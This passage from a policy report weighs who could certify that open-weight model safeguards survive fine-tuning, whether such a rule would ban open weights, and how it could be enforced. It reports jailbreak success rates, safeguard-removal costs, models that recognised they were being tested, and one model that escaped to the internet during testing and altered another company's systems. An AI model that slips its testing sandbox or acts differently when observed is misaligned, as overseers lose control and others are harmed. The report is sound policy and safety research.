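Two of ENISA's examples show why the window matters. In the first, a card holds only its owner's keys, and the issuer deactivates them within days of a reported loss, so an attack that takes a week is useless. In the second, the card holds keys for the whole system, and extracting them can be worthwhile even if it takes a year. Published weights are like the second card, whereas a hosted model is more like the first because the host can close an abuser's account.

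Delay is still useful, because if removing a safeguard takes a year, society has a year to prepare for the capability it blocks. But a regulator would have to justify the required delay by what defenders could do in that time, which is a much simpler question for a safe.

### Copies and replacements

Once a team has removed a safeguard from a model, anyone can copy the result, whereas a burglar has to break into each safe separately. If the team spends $1 million and 10,000 people download the modified model, the removal costs $100 per download, though most of those people pay nothing.

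ENISA acknowledges that attackers don't always share their methods, especially when they are rival criminal groups hoping to profit. A government might also keep a retrained model to itself. But so many people publish models with their safeguards removed that a regulator should assume someone will share the next one.

An attacker who can copy a model also loses little when an attempt fails. An attack on a smart card may destroy it, and the scoring table gives points for needing many cards. For a production run of 20,000, ENISA treats an attack as impractical if an attacker would need 1,025 or more cards to develop it. Someone attacking a model can save a clean copy before every attempt. The nearest equivalent to a FIPS 140-3 device that erases its keys is a defence that tries to ruin a model's general ability when someone retrains it for harm. Copying undermines this defence because the attacker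 can reload the original weights and try different settings.

Smart cards also leave circulation. ENISA estimates that issuers normally replace a generation of cards after three to five years and may change system-wide keys about as often. Certificates under the EU's scheme expire. When one does, or when an attack gets easier, a bank can issue better cards. A developer can publish a better model, but anyone who kept the old weights can still use them.

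Meanwhile, the old model's score is likely to fall. ENISA expects to revise its equipment list as computing power grows and tools get cheaper. If rented eight-chip machines came to count as standard equipment, Rowan's first total would drop from 22 to 18, and its rating would fall from Enhanced-Basic to Basic with no change to the model. Evaluators also stop giving points for the effort of developing a new attack technique once the certification body decides the technique has become established. A rating for open weights would need a similar rule.

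### What a regulator could borrow

Named classes of attacker would make a rule easier to understand. "Resists a professional team" means more to most people than a number of tokens, if the rule defines the team by its size, money, time and skills. The classes would need new boundaries, because Basic and High describe people who attack smart cards. Each hazard should also have its own class names, because a team that can teach a model virology may know little about hacking.

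The way evaluators test smart cards would carry over well to AI models. ENISA suggests about three person-months of testing for a new chip, and a laboratory that departs from this has to explain why. ENISA also publishes a catalogue of attacks that evaluators must at least consider, and it encourages laboratories to look for new ones.

Extrapolating from a short attack is riskier for models than for smart cards. Evaluators rarely attack a card for more than three months, but they may estimate that a full attack would take longer if they have solid measurements of how the work grows. Nobody has a comparable way to predict fine-tuning, so testers of models would have to run attacks to the end of the budget and repeat them. EN 1143-1 can require as few as one test of a safe for each kind of access.

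A certificate for a model should be dated and list the attacks the testers tried. This information would be most useful when a developer wanted to reuse a safeguard in a new model, because a regulator could see which attacks had appeared since the last test and require the developer to test the safeguard against them before releasing the new model.

The regulator should leave out points for the risk of detection and for repeating the attack. Those points make sense only for objects that thieves have to break into one at a time, so Rowan's certificate should be based on the score of 13.

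## Who could certify that safeguards survive fine-tuning?

Certifying an open-weight model requires more than the few months and sample cards a laboratory needs to rate a smart card. Testers need the weights before release, and they have to try to make the model dangerous. Several kinds of organisation already do parts of this work, but none does all of it.

### What the work requires

A certifier needs full access to the weights, as Tse and colleagues recommend. Outside testers more often get an API, which lets their programs send requests to a hosted model.

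The certifier also has to know that the developer will publish the same file the certifier tested. OpenAI gave outside assessors early versions of GPT-5, a hosted model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). A developer that kept training after the test could publish a file quite different from the one tested. A certificate should therefore identify the exact file by its cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if any weight changes.

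Testing whether a safeguard survives a $1 million attack means spending at least that much on computing to mount one, and running it with five random seeds could cost $5 million. A broad search with short attacks is much cheaper. At $370 a run, the earlier estimate for a model with 100 billion weights, the 360 runs per model in *TamperBench* would cost about $133,000. A sensible laboratory would search widely first, then run the few most promising attacks at full length.

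The attacks also need hazardous material, such as a good set of virology texts for retraining a filtered model. The closer the material comes to actual weapons, the fewer people can lawfully hold it.

Secure premises matter because testers may end up with a capable model that has no safeguards. If the model fails the test, the developer has to keep it private, so a leak from the laboratory would amount to a release. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, consulted 39 experts on such risks and drew up a matrix of the dangers of each type of access. A model can also cause harm without being stolen. MacCarthy (2026) recounts in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that, during cybersecurity testing of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a mistake by the outside testing company Irregular let the model reach the internet, where it altered another company's internal systems.

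Testers could work at the developer's site to reduce the risk of leaks. But the developer might then watch the tests and learn attacks that the regulator wanted to keep secret for the next model.

The table compares four candidates. The entries are rough judgements.

| Need | Developer's committee | Government institute | Private evaluator | Accredited laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased weights | Already has them | Only if the developer agrees | Only if the developer agrees | Only if the developer agrees |
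| Computing | Ample | Depends on its budget | Usually limited | Would have to rent or buy it |
| Skill in attacking models | High | High | High | Mostly in other products |
| Hazardous material | Some | Best placed to hold it | Limited | Little |
| Secure premises | Yes | Yes | Varies | Yes |
| Independence from the developer | No | Yes | Depends on the contract | Partial, since the developer pays |

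### A committee inside the company

DeepSeek's ethics committee decides whether to release L2 and L3 weights. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. Liu reports that the members come from the management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and that the company invites outside experts when necessary.

Such a committee has access to everything listed in the table except independence. DeepSeek keeps the teams that evaluate safety separate from those that manage releases, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*. That separation is weaker when the committee decides on a release, because its members include people from product and operations, who may have good commercial reasons to want one.

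A regulator could still rely on such a committee to stop a release, since a company has little to gain from inventing a failure. The regulator would have much less reason to trust the committee's approval without outside confirmation.

### Government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute has tested frontier models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute and its American counterpart, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both tested GPT-5 before its release. The Future of Life Institute reports that no outside tester had continuous access for more than three weeks, and that the deepest access was an API to a version without filters or refusal training.

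That version suits a worst-case test of capability, but it can't show how much work removing the refusals takes. Three weeks is also much shorter than the three months allowed for a professional team in the example fine-tuning budget.

The American evaluations of open-weight models came after the models were released. NIST (2025) found that DeepSeek's most secure model at the time responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American reference models. In April 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. In July, it judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Tse and colleagues also cite the British institute's July 2026 comparison of leading open-weight models with the frontier on cyber skills. These results help people choose a model and governments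 follow the trend, but they came too late to affect a release, and none measures resistance to fine-tuning.

The US government also runs a voluntary safety review for new models, but little about it is public. MacCarthy wrote in August 2026 that the review apparently excludes open-weight models. He argues that Meta's plan to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 was no reason to test it less rigorously than the hosted Muse Spark 1.1.

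Government institutes are the best candidates to certify safeguards against biological and chemical hazards, because a state can clear staff to handle restricted material. They are independent of the developer but not of their own government. For example, NIST's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models included a count of how often they repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. That count may matter to American buyers, but a Chinese developer could reasonably wonder whether NIST would judge its safeguards neutrally.

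### Private evaluators

Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) describe in *Security Stress Test* how their research group, FAR.AI, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro soon after its release. The model refused every direct harmful request, but three kinds of jailbreak succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every field tested. One of them, a prompt posted on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model, worked unchanged and took about 15 minutes' effort.

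FAR.AI sent all of these attacks through DeepSeek's official API. The weights were already public, so the team could have fine-tuned them, but prompts worked so well that it had little need to. Its role was closer to a certifier's with Inkling, which Thinking Machines let it test before release.

Concordia AI's November assessment of a later version of V4 Pro offers a useful template for a contract. DeepSeek had no say in the findings, and it agreed in advance to a fee that didn't depend on the results. But the testers had only API access, and on some standard tests they saw frequent signs that the model recognised it was being tested.

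Concordia has other ties to the industry. It helped write the framework that DeepSeek takes its red lines from. It also wrote a framework with Z.ai, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was one of the models Concordia compared with DeepSeek's. These ties aren't evidence of bias, and many competent testers will have similar ones because the field is so small. A certification scheme would still need to disclose such ties and exclude testers who had helped design the safeguard under test.

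According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), the Beijing group Fangcun AI tested another DeepSeek model in October without taking money, computing resources or private access from the company. It ran 34 evaluations through the public API. This made it more independent than Concordia, but gave it no more access than any customer. Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* that Fangcun and another firm, Alice, worked with Tencent in November to test its Hy4 model before release. Chinese developers are therefore already letting outsiders test models before release, though this is still short of letting them retrain the weights.

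### Accredited laboratories

AI testing lacks a system like the one for certifying cryptographic devices under FIPS 140-3. In that system, an accreditation body first checks that a laboratory is competent. The manufacturer then pays the laboratory to test its product, and a government programme reviews the report and decides whether to issue a certificate. The laboratory therefore can't grant a certificate to please the manufacturer.

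These laboratories know how to protect trade secrets and follow a fixed method, but teaching a language model virology takes different skills from probing a chip. They would have to hire machine-learning engineers and biologists, or work with an institute that already has them.

Audit firms are also entering the field. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a new service from the accountants' body AICPA and a company called AIUC. It combines SOC 2, a common examination of a company's security controls, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Quarterly tests suit a hosted product that its owner can repair, but for published weights they could only record when the safeguard had stopped working.

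Desai's company sells accredited AI audits, so she has an interest in demand for them, but her description of the skills involved is sensible. Technical evaluators understand models and attacks, auditors understand evidence and controls, and neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. Certifying durability requires both kinds of expertise, because someone has to try to break the safeguard and someone has to confirm that the developer submitted the right file and didn't hide an earlier failure.

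### The audits that are coming

Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes the law, SB 315, as the first state law of its kind. Because the duty applies to developers rather than to particular releases, it could cover a large company that publishes weights. But the audit need not happen before a release. If auditors finish in January and the company publishes a model in March, they may not examine it until ten months later. They would probably check the durability of safeguards only if the company's own safety framework made promises about it. A smaller company with a capable open-weight model might not need an audit.

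At the federal level, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the voluntary White House accord in September 2026. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* notes that federal legislation could follow. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed to in December. By 31 December, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place and aims to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

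None of these dated commitments mentions open weights or fine-tuning. The auditors are supposed to assess whether a company's controls work, but Desai points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do this, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could keep the promise by hiring either a team that attacks its models or a firm that reads its procedures.

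Google, Meta and OpenAI have all published weights, so their auditors could choose to examine durability. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have not signed.

### Who pays and who chooses

Developers will probably pay for certification, as manufacturers do for other products. A fee fixed in advance, like Concordia's, doesn't depend on the verdict, but the hope of another contract may still influence the certifier. Developers can also put pressure on certifiers by controlling what they publish. OpenAI reviews what its outside testers publish for confidentiality and accuracy. This is reasonable for protecting trade secrets, but a certifier must be free to report a failure that the developer disputes.

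The choice of laboratory matters at least as much. Suppose a model has a weak safeguard, and three laboratories would detect the weakness with probabilities of 90%, 80% and 50%. A developer that can choose will go to the third and pass half the time. If it can try all three and submit only the best result, it will pass unless all of them detect the weakness:

1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5) = 64%

If the regulator instead assigns one laboratory at random and accepts no other result, the chance of passing falls to about 27%. The regulator could also collect the fee and pay the laboratory directly. If every test had to be entered in a public register before it began, developers could not quietly abandon tests that were going badly.

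### When a certificate turns out to be wrong

Tse and colleagues say it is unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model to cause harm. A certifier would be another possible defendant. If it were liable for every harm that a certified model later caused, one disaster could cost it thousands of times its fee, and few laboratories would take the work. With no liability, it would lose little by being careless.

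A workable rule would make a laboratory liable for negligence, such as skipping a required attack or concealing a successful one, but not for failing to foresee an attack invented later. The certificate's wording would matter a great deal, because a court can check whether a model "resisted these attacks on this date", while calling it "safe for open release" invites a lawsuit whenever something goes wrong.

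Once someone breaks a certified model's safeguards, the certifier has few remedies, because copies of the model stay in circulation. The certifier can withdraw the certificate, warn the people who defend against the hazard, and retest other models that use the same safeguard. It can refuse to certify new models that use it until the developer fixes the weakness. A regulator could order hosting platforms and cloud companies to stop offering the weights, which MacCarthy argues would make dangerous models harder to get.

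The certifier also has to decide how much to publish. Struppek and colleagues write that FAR.AI reports a weakness to the developer if the developer can patch it, and shares it with the wider community if nobody can. Sharing it helps people decide whether to rely on a model. But complete instructions for restoring a model's knowledge of pathogens would mostly help attackers, so a certifier should announce that the safeguard has failed and give the method only to other vetted testers.

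A record of these failures would also help a regulator judge the laboratories. If outsiders broke eight of one laboratory's ten certified models within a year, but only two of another's ten, the regulator would have a reason to suspend the first laboratory, at least if both had tested similar models.

### Certificates from another country

A developer could look for a lenient country as well as a lenient laboratory. Common Criteria, an older security testing scheme, offers a partial answer. About thirty governments recognise one another's certificates under the scheme, but only up to a modest level of testing, and China is not among them.

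Governments would find it harder to recognize each other's certifications for dangerous AI capabilities. Each would need to know that the other's attacks were strong enough, but neither would want to share hidden attacks or weapons-related training data. They could instead exchange deliberately weakened models and compare how many each institute caught, which would test the institutes without revealing their methods. The weakened models could have gaps in harmless subjects, such as medicine or a rare programming language.

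MacCarthy wants the United States to require both foreign and domestic models to pass its safety reviews before entering its market, and to use this requirement as leverage for cooperation with China. The European Union has started by considering what qualifications and independence outside testers should have. In 2026, the European AI Office selected 20 organisations for a workshop on this question, including Concordia AI, which is based in Beijing. Concordia AI may therefore influence a European standard, which might make the standard easier for Chinese developers to accept.

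### Dividing the work

No candidate meets every need, but the candidates could share the job. The developer would run its own worst-case test and hand over the complete record, including failed defences. The developer's committee could stop the release but not approve it alone. A model that remained harmless even after this test would need only a check of the results.

For a dangerous model, the regulator would assign an accredited laboratory to confirm the file's identity, inspect the filtering records and run the published catalogue of attacks. A government institute would add hidden attacks and handle restricted material. Private evaluators would design new attacks and take part in those hidden tests under contract, but would have no role in evaluating models they had advised on. The regulator would issue or refuse the certificate, and outside researchers would keep attacking the model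 after release.

Certification could take place during a staged release, before the weights are published. With GLM-5.3, for example, vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings, wider access through an API followed, and Z.ai then published the weights. For certification to work at that stage, testers would need to receive the weights, and the developer would have to wait for the result before publishing them.

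Testers have no general right to see weights before publication, so they depend on the developer's invitation. No public body assigns them, pays them or keeps a register of their results. A laboratory cannot be accredited for durability testing as it can for FIPS 140-3 testing, because an accreditor needs an agreed test to judge the laboratory against, and researchers have not yet agreed on one.

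## Would the requirement amount to a ban on open weights?

If nobody can certify that a safeguard is durable, a rule that demands such a certificate prevents release, even if the word "ban" appears nowhere in it. Critics of AI regulation have made similar arguments since at least 2024. Applied to tamper resistance, the argument runs:

1. Before publishing a covered model's weights, the developer must show that its safeguards survive a meaningful fine-tuning budget.
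2. No known method makes safeguards that reliably do so.
3. Therefore nobody can publish the weights of a covered model.

Opponents of the requirement accept that no method works, and argue that a law shouldn't require something nobody can do. Supporters reply that it would apply to few models, since a sensible rule covers only dangerous ones. Some supporters also doubt that every method fails, and point to data filtering. Others accept the opponents' whole argument but think dangerous models should stay private until somebody invents a better safeguard.

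The conclusion applies only to covered models. The rule would ban open weights in general only if it covered most of the models people want to download.

### A ban in all but name

The dispute over banning open models intensified in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones at a fraction of the cost, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). American officials were weighing restrictions. According to PPC Land, they had earlier considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if the companies guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who worried about stifling innovation blocked it. Few companies could honestly have given such a guarantee, so the order might have worked as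 a ban even though it was written as a safety condition.

On 24 July, Microsoft published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By early August it had 235 signatories, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), including Nvidia, Meta, Amazon, Google and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. EleutherAI also signed, and it had worked with the UK AI Security Institute on filtering dangerous material out of training data, so opposing a ban doesn't mean opposing durable safeguards.

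The signatories concede that developers lose control of published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace or reverse. They still argue against prohibition, because defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and relying on a few closed models would create a few points where everything could fail at once. Amodei replied for Anthropic that biology may favour attackers, since preparing a defence against a new virus takes years. The signatories' argument is more convincing for cyberattack, where a defender can use a model to find a flaw and fix it the same day.

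The letter never mentions tamper resistance. Its signatories welcome "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation", but they want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and warn against "premature restrictions". Many of them would probably call a tamper-resistance rule premature, because it would block a model's release before the model had harmed anyone, using tests that many researchers consider immature.

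Mike Masnick, who runs the technology-policy site Techdirt, summarises Anthropic's position as opposing a ban on open weights while seeking to ban "all the conditions that make quality open weight models possible" (Techdirt, 2026). He mainly objects to Anthropic's proposed crackdown on distillation, but he also criticises its call for mandatory safety testing. He agrees that testing matters, but expects a legal mandate to turn into box-checking that only the largest companies can afford. He adds that vetting technologies in advance tends to work badly, and that Americans have usually let a technology go ahead and dealt with misuse as it appeared.

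That habit works best when a company can repair or withdraw a harmful product, and a developer can't do either with published weights. Masnick's point about expense is harder to answer, because it holds even if the testing is justified.

The software developer Xe Iaso makes the same complaint more bluntly in *Anthropic posted cringe on main* (2026), arguing that anyone who advocates a policy that amounts to a ban is advocating a ban.

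### The objections to SB 1047

Open-source developers had made the argument in more detail in 2024, when they opposed SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. Mozilla (2024), writing jointly with EleutherAI and Hugging Face, objected that the bill would require developers to certify outcomes that were "difficult if not impossible to responsibly certify", especially for modified copies of their models. The three organisations compared a model to a word processor, whose maker can't promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note.

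Howard (2024) used the same comparison in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*. He concluded that if creators of general-purpose tools were liable for misuse, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could make them. He wanted the state to regulate risky uses of AI, such as those in healthcare and criminal justice, but not its development. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* quoted Jon Askonas of the Foundation for American Innovation, who warned of "indefinite liability for any adversarial re-training".

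The word-processor comparison is weak for the most dangerous models, because they might supply expertise that an attacker lacks, whereas a word processor only makes a blackmailer's letter easier to type. Regulating uses also does little to stop someone who is already planning a serious crime in private. Setting a finite fine-tuning budget would answer part of Askonas's objection, since the developer would be responsible only for what an attacker could do within it.

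However, officials who favoured the bill supported the developers on the technical point. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) analysed a version that made the original developer responsible for fine-tuning that used up to nearly a third of the original training computation. The committee wrote, "It is not clear that this is possible." According to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI had also said that fine-tuning begins to change its models' behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens. The developer would therefore have been responsible for up to about 20 million times as much fine-tuning as it takes to start changing a model's behaviour.

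### Weights that nobody can adapt

A safeguard could also pass the test but leave a model that few people want. A company that downloads a model it can't retrain can still keep its data private, and nobody can withdraw the model. But the signatories of the Microsoft letter also want organisations to "adapt models to their own needs" and to own the specialised abilities they add. A safeguard that resisted all further training would prevent most of that.

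A durable safeguard therefore has to block some kinds of learning and allow others. Nothing in the weights can check who is using them or why. Fine-tuning software adjusts them in the same way for a hospital as for an attacker, and only the content of the training data differs.

Data filtering handles this fairly well, because a model that never learned virology can still learn a hospital's paperwork or a neglected language. But a vaccine laboratory wants to teach the model much of what an attacker would, so a safeguard would probably block both. Methods that train a model against simulated attacks have also weakened models in other areas. TAR, for example, reduced general knowledge.

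### Blocking only what is dangerous

*Thoughts on SB 1047*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay supporting the bill, acknowledges that it would in effect have banned developers from openly releasing models with hazardous capabilities. The essay calls this a "reasonable trade-off" because nobody can undo an open release, but doesn't consider the question entirely clear-cut.

The essay also points out that a developer could have openly released a very large model after testing it and finding no hazardous capability, although the bill is often said to have banned all such releases. *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, a blog post about the bill, likewise says that a developer who shows a model is too weak to help build nuclear weapons may release it.

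A tamper-resistance rule could work the same way if it required durable safeguards only for models that failed a worst-case test. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b would pass such a test under OpenAI's own threshold.

Much also depends on what a developer has to "show". The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* objected that developers would have to guarantee that nobody could misuse their models, which no developer can do. But *Asterisk/Zvi* points out that the bill asked for "reasonable assurance", which probably meant doing the kind of testing that leading companies already did. Developers could also, at least in principle, satisfy a rule that required safeguards to survive a list of attacks. A short list of easy attacks would make release possible, but passing would then be weaker evidence that the safeguards resist tampering.

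Supporters also dispute the claim that no safeguard can work. Filtered models have survived much longer attacks than other models have, and Amodei mentions modular training as promising. A developer could therefore try to make a dangerous model pass, as with the invented model Birch. However, nobody has published a successful attempt on a model that was dangerous to begin with.

If every method fails, supporters can still argue that the rule works as intended, since it blocks only models that nobody can make safe. *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* objects that some critics notice that ordinary safety requirements conflict with releasing highly capable models, then seem to propose having no safety requirements. One could equally conclude that developers shouldn't release those models.

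This reply is strong if the blocked models are dangerous, which depends on where the regulator sets the threshold. *Thoughts on SB 1047* supports the bill but makes several points that an opponent could agree with. It suggests that the bill's threshold was probably too low. One of the tests it proposes is whether a small team of moderately competent people could use the model to kill more than a million people in one incident. It also says that banning open models would probably be a mistake if they posed no substantial risk, and it expects regulators and companies to err on the side of caution.

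MacCarthy is right that removable safeguards are worth having against casual misuse, but they can't support a claim that a dangerous model is safe to publish. He rejects using the same technical weakness to argue for the opposite policy, that models shouldn't be reviewed before release if users can strip their controls in minutes. People can also remove safety features from closed models, and he thinks the chance of removal is no reason to leave them out.

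### What each budget would block

The table shows whether any published method is known to pass at three attack budgets. Each budget covers only the cost of renting computing for one attack, at the prices used earlier. The rows sort models by what they can do after testers remove their refusals. "No" means that nobody has shown that a method passes.

| Ability without refusals | About $100 | About $10,000 | About $10 million |
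|---|---|---|---|
| Well below the danger line | Yes, with no durable safeguard | Yes, with no durable safeguard | Unclear, because this much training could add dangerous abilities |
| Just above the line, in biology | Not yet, though filtering has survived about $25 on a small model | No | No |
| Far above the line | No | No | No |

A developer whose model is well below the danger line can easily meet the requirement at the two smaller budgets, because it has to run a worst-case test but doesn't need a durable safeguard. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss-120b is the best evidence that a fairly capable model can pass, since the researchers had in mind an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget. At $10 million, the test is weak evidence about the released model, because an attacker could train a new 100-billion-weight model for about that sum.

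For biology at $100, the rule is a real test, because a developer who had filtered its training data carefully might pass or fail, and either result would be informative. On a model with 6.9 billion weights, $100 buys about 1.2 billion tokens of training, four times as many as in the longest attack that O'Brien and colleagues tried on their filtered models. On a model with 100 billion weights, it buys only about 80 million tokens, but nobody has published a test of a filtered model that large.

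But $100 is a very low barrier. A safeguard that held only up to that sum would stop few people with a serious plan, unless data and skill added much more to the cost.

If safeguards must withstand an attacker with $10,000, the rule effectively bans the release of dangerous models. On a model with 100 billion weights, that sum buys about 27 times as many tokens as O'Brien and colleagues used. If the attacker has $10 million, no safeguard on a model of that size could pass, because retraining the model would cost less than that. A model that cost $1 billion to train could pass in principle, since the attacker's budget would be only 1% of the training cost.

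*Thoughts on SB 1047* suggests measuring the budget against the cost of training. It would count a model as hazardous if extra training could make it hazardous for less than 25% of the original computation and cost, and it offers 2% as an acceptable compromise. For the model with 100 billion weights, those limits come to roughly $2.5 million and $200,000. Either limit would currently prohibit the release of any model that was dangerous without its safeguards.

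The requirement would therefore amount to a ban on releasing the weights of dangerous models if they had to withstand a tampering budget large enough to trouble a determined attacker. It would not ban models that are harmless even without their refusals, which would be most of the models people download if the regulator set the danger threshold sensibly.

That could change quickly as models improve. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a British government estimate from July that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. If a closed model crossed a fixed danger line today, an open one might follow within a year. The rule, until then a formality, would become a ban. A legislature could easily pass it while every open model was still below the line and not realise this would happen.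 It would be more honest to state in the rule that no known safeguard passes at the chosen budget, so models above the line must stay private until one does.

### Who would bear the cost

Testing costs more relative to training for small models. A search with 360 short attacks would cost about 1.4% as much as training a model with 100 billion weights, and 19% as much as training one with 6.9 billion. A capability threshold would exempt most small models, but a small laboratory with one capable model would still need skilled testers, secure premises and hazardous data, which cost much the same whatever the size of the company.

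Large companies might even benefit. Critics such as David Sacks, a Trump administration adviser, say scrutiny of open models could entrench the biggest firms, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). In a letter about SB 1047, House Science Committee Democrats warned that if only a few major firms had to comply, those firms might influence the regulatory process to protect their power. The Democrats asked for ways to help small firms meet the same requirements.

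An early version of SB 1047 let developers claim an exemption for a model that was weaker than one already exempted, according to *Thoughts on SB 1047*. Only those training the strongest models would have had to make a safety argument from scratch. Legislators later removed the provision. A tamper-resistance rule could include a similar exemption, but regulators would have to compare the models after fine-tuning, because a model that relies on refusals might look weaker than an approved, filtered one at release, yet become more dangerous once an attacker had retrained both.

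Start-ups usually build on other companies' models. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which had invested in nearly 100 AI development companies, claimed that SB 1047 would apply to anyone who modified a covered model in any way. That seems mistaken, at least for the version the Californian committee analysed, which defined a developer as someone who used large amounts of computation to train or fine-tune a model. Start-ups are more likely to be harmed by having fewer models to build on. AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, warned that the bill would limit start-ups' access to advanced models and make them more dependent on proprietary systems. In July 2026, Harry Godfrey of the Little Tech Association called a ban on open models an "existential threat to hundreds of companies", as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights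 Models* (2026).

A rule covering only the few most dangerous models would do less damage. The Microsoft letter itself recommends efficient, specialised models for most work and frontier models only for frontier problems. If that advice is right, most start-ups could manage without open access to those few models. But a regulator has to block the whole model even if the danger lies only in biology, so a start-up that wanted it for translation would lose it too unless the developer produced a filtered version.

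Academics would lose research material. Howard says that nearly all academic AI research, including work on safety, depends on open source. Most published tests of tamper resistance, for example, used open models. If larger models stayed private, outside researchers would find it harder to develop the safeguards needed to release them. The rule could therefore keep those models private for longer, unless developers gave the researchers controlled access to the weights.

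Countries without a leading AI developer would have to rent more of their AI from abroad, and another government can cut off that supply. In June 2026 the United States imposed what The Next Web describes as the first export-control measure aimed at specific AI models. Techdirt notes that government action made Anthropic's hosted model Fable 5 unavailable for a while. A downloaded model would have kept working. The same countries may also have the weakest defences against misuse of a model whose safeguards have been removed, and they would have no vote on where the United States or the European Union set the danger threshold.

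## Could the requirement be enforced while other developers release freely?

A US or EU rule mainly binds companies that those authorities can fine, and most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Hedlin names GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. If the United States stopped an American company from publishing a dangerous model, a Chinese company might publish a similar one a few months later. The American rule's value would depend on how long that took and who used the time.

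### Where a government could step in

Before release, one company holds the weights, so a regulator can demand tests, refuse permission and fine a developer that publishes anyway. No measure can fully keep the weights from attackers once they are published. But an American rule would currently stop few dangerous releases, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already keep their strongest models private.

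Chinese developers also publish through American websites. Moonshot AI uploaded Kimi K3 to Hugging Face, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026). The site also holds more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen. A government could order such a platform to remove a model that had not met the requirement. This would make the model harder for casual users to find, but anyone with a copy could host it abroad. The platform would also struggle to recognise modified versions, since their hashes would differ from the original's.

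Cloud providers matter most for very large models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips. Few attackers own that much hardware, but many could rent it. Renting 64 H100s would cost about $190 an hour at late-November prices. A provider could check customers' identities and refuse to run listed models, but to detect them it would have to inspect what customers do on rented machines. This control would not cover smaller models that people can run at home. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) nevertheless favours focusing on the firms that provide access to models, and abandoning export controls that fail to achieve their aims.

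Commercial users are the easiest to deter because they have lawyers and assets. In the dispute over Chinese models, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Legitimate businesses would probably obey a ban on using an uncertified model, but criminals would not. Once copies are on foreign servers, no American or European regulator can find them all or order their deletion.

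### A lead of four to seven months

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, measured how many months leading open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber ability. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short cybersecurity tasks. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, released that June, did about as well as Anthropic's closed model Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The models also attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in that attack as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

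AISI therefore estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The open models were also cheaper to use. At advertised prices, a long run on the simulated network cost roughly $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

These figures cover only cyber abilities, and the simulated networks had no active defenders. They also may not hold for the newest models. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in closed models in April 2026, and cautioned that its results don't predict whether open models will make similar jumps. In a later test by AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 was the best open model at cyberattack but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. For AI abilities in general, AISI has cited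 outside data that put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months.

On these figures, the United States might gain about half a year if it alone blocked the release of a model at the closed frontier. It would gain almost no time by blocking an American model no more capable than Kimi K3.

### Who the delay holds back

A half-year delay is useful if it slows attackers more than defenders. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models mathematically when that happens.

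Commey distinguishes three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal a comparable model, distil one from a hosted service or use a foreign release. Defenders, including many small teams that maintain software, want the model to help them find and fix flaws but may have fewer ways to get a substitute. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is public and easy to use.

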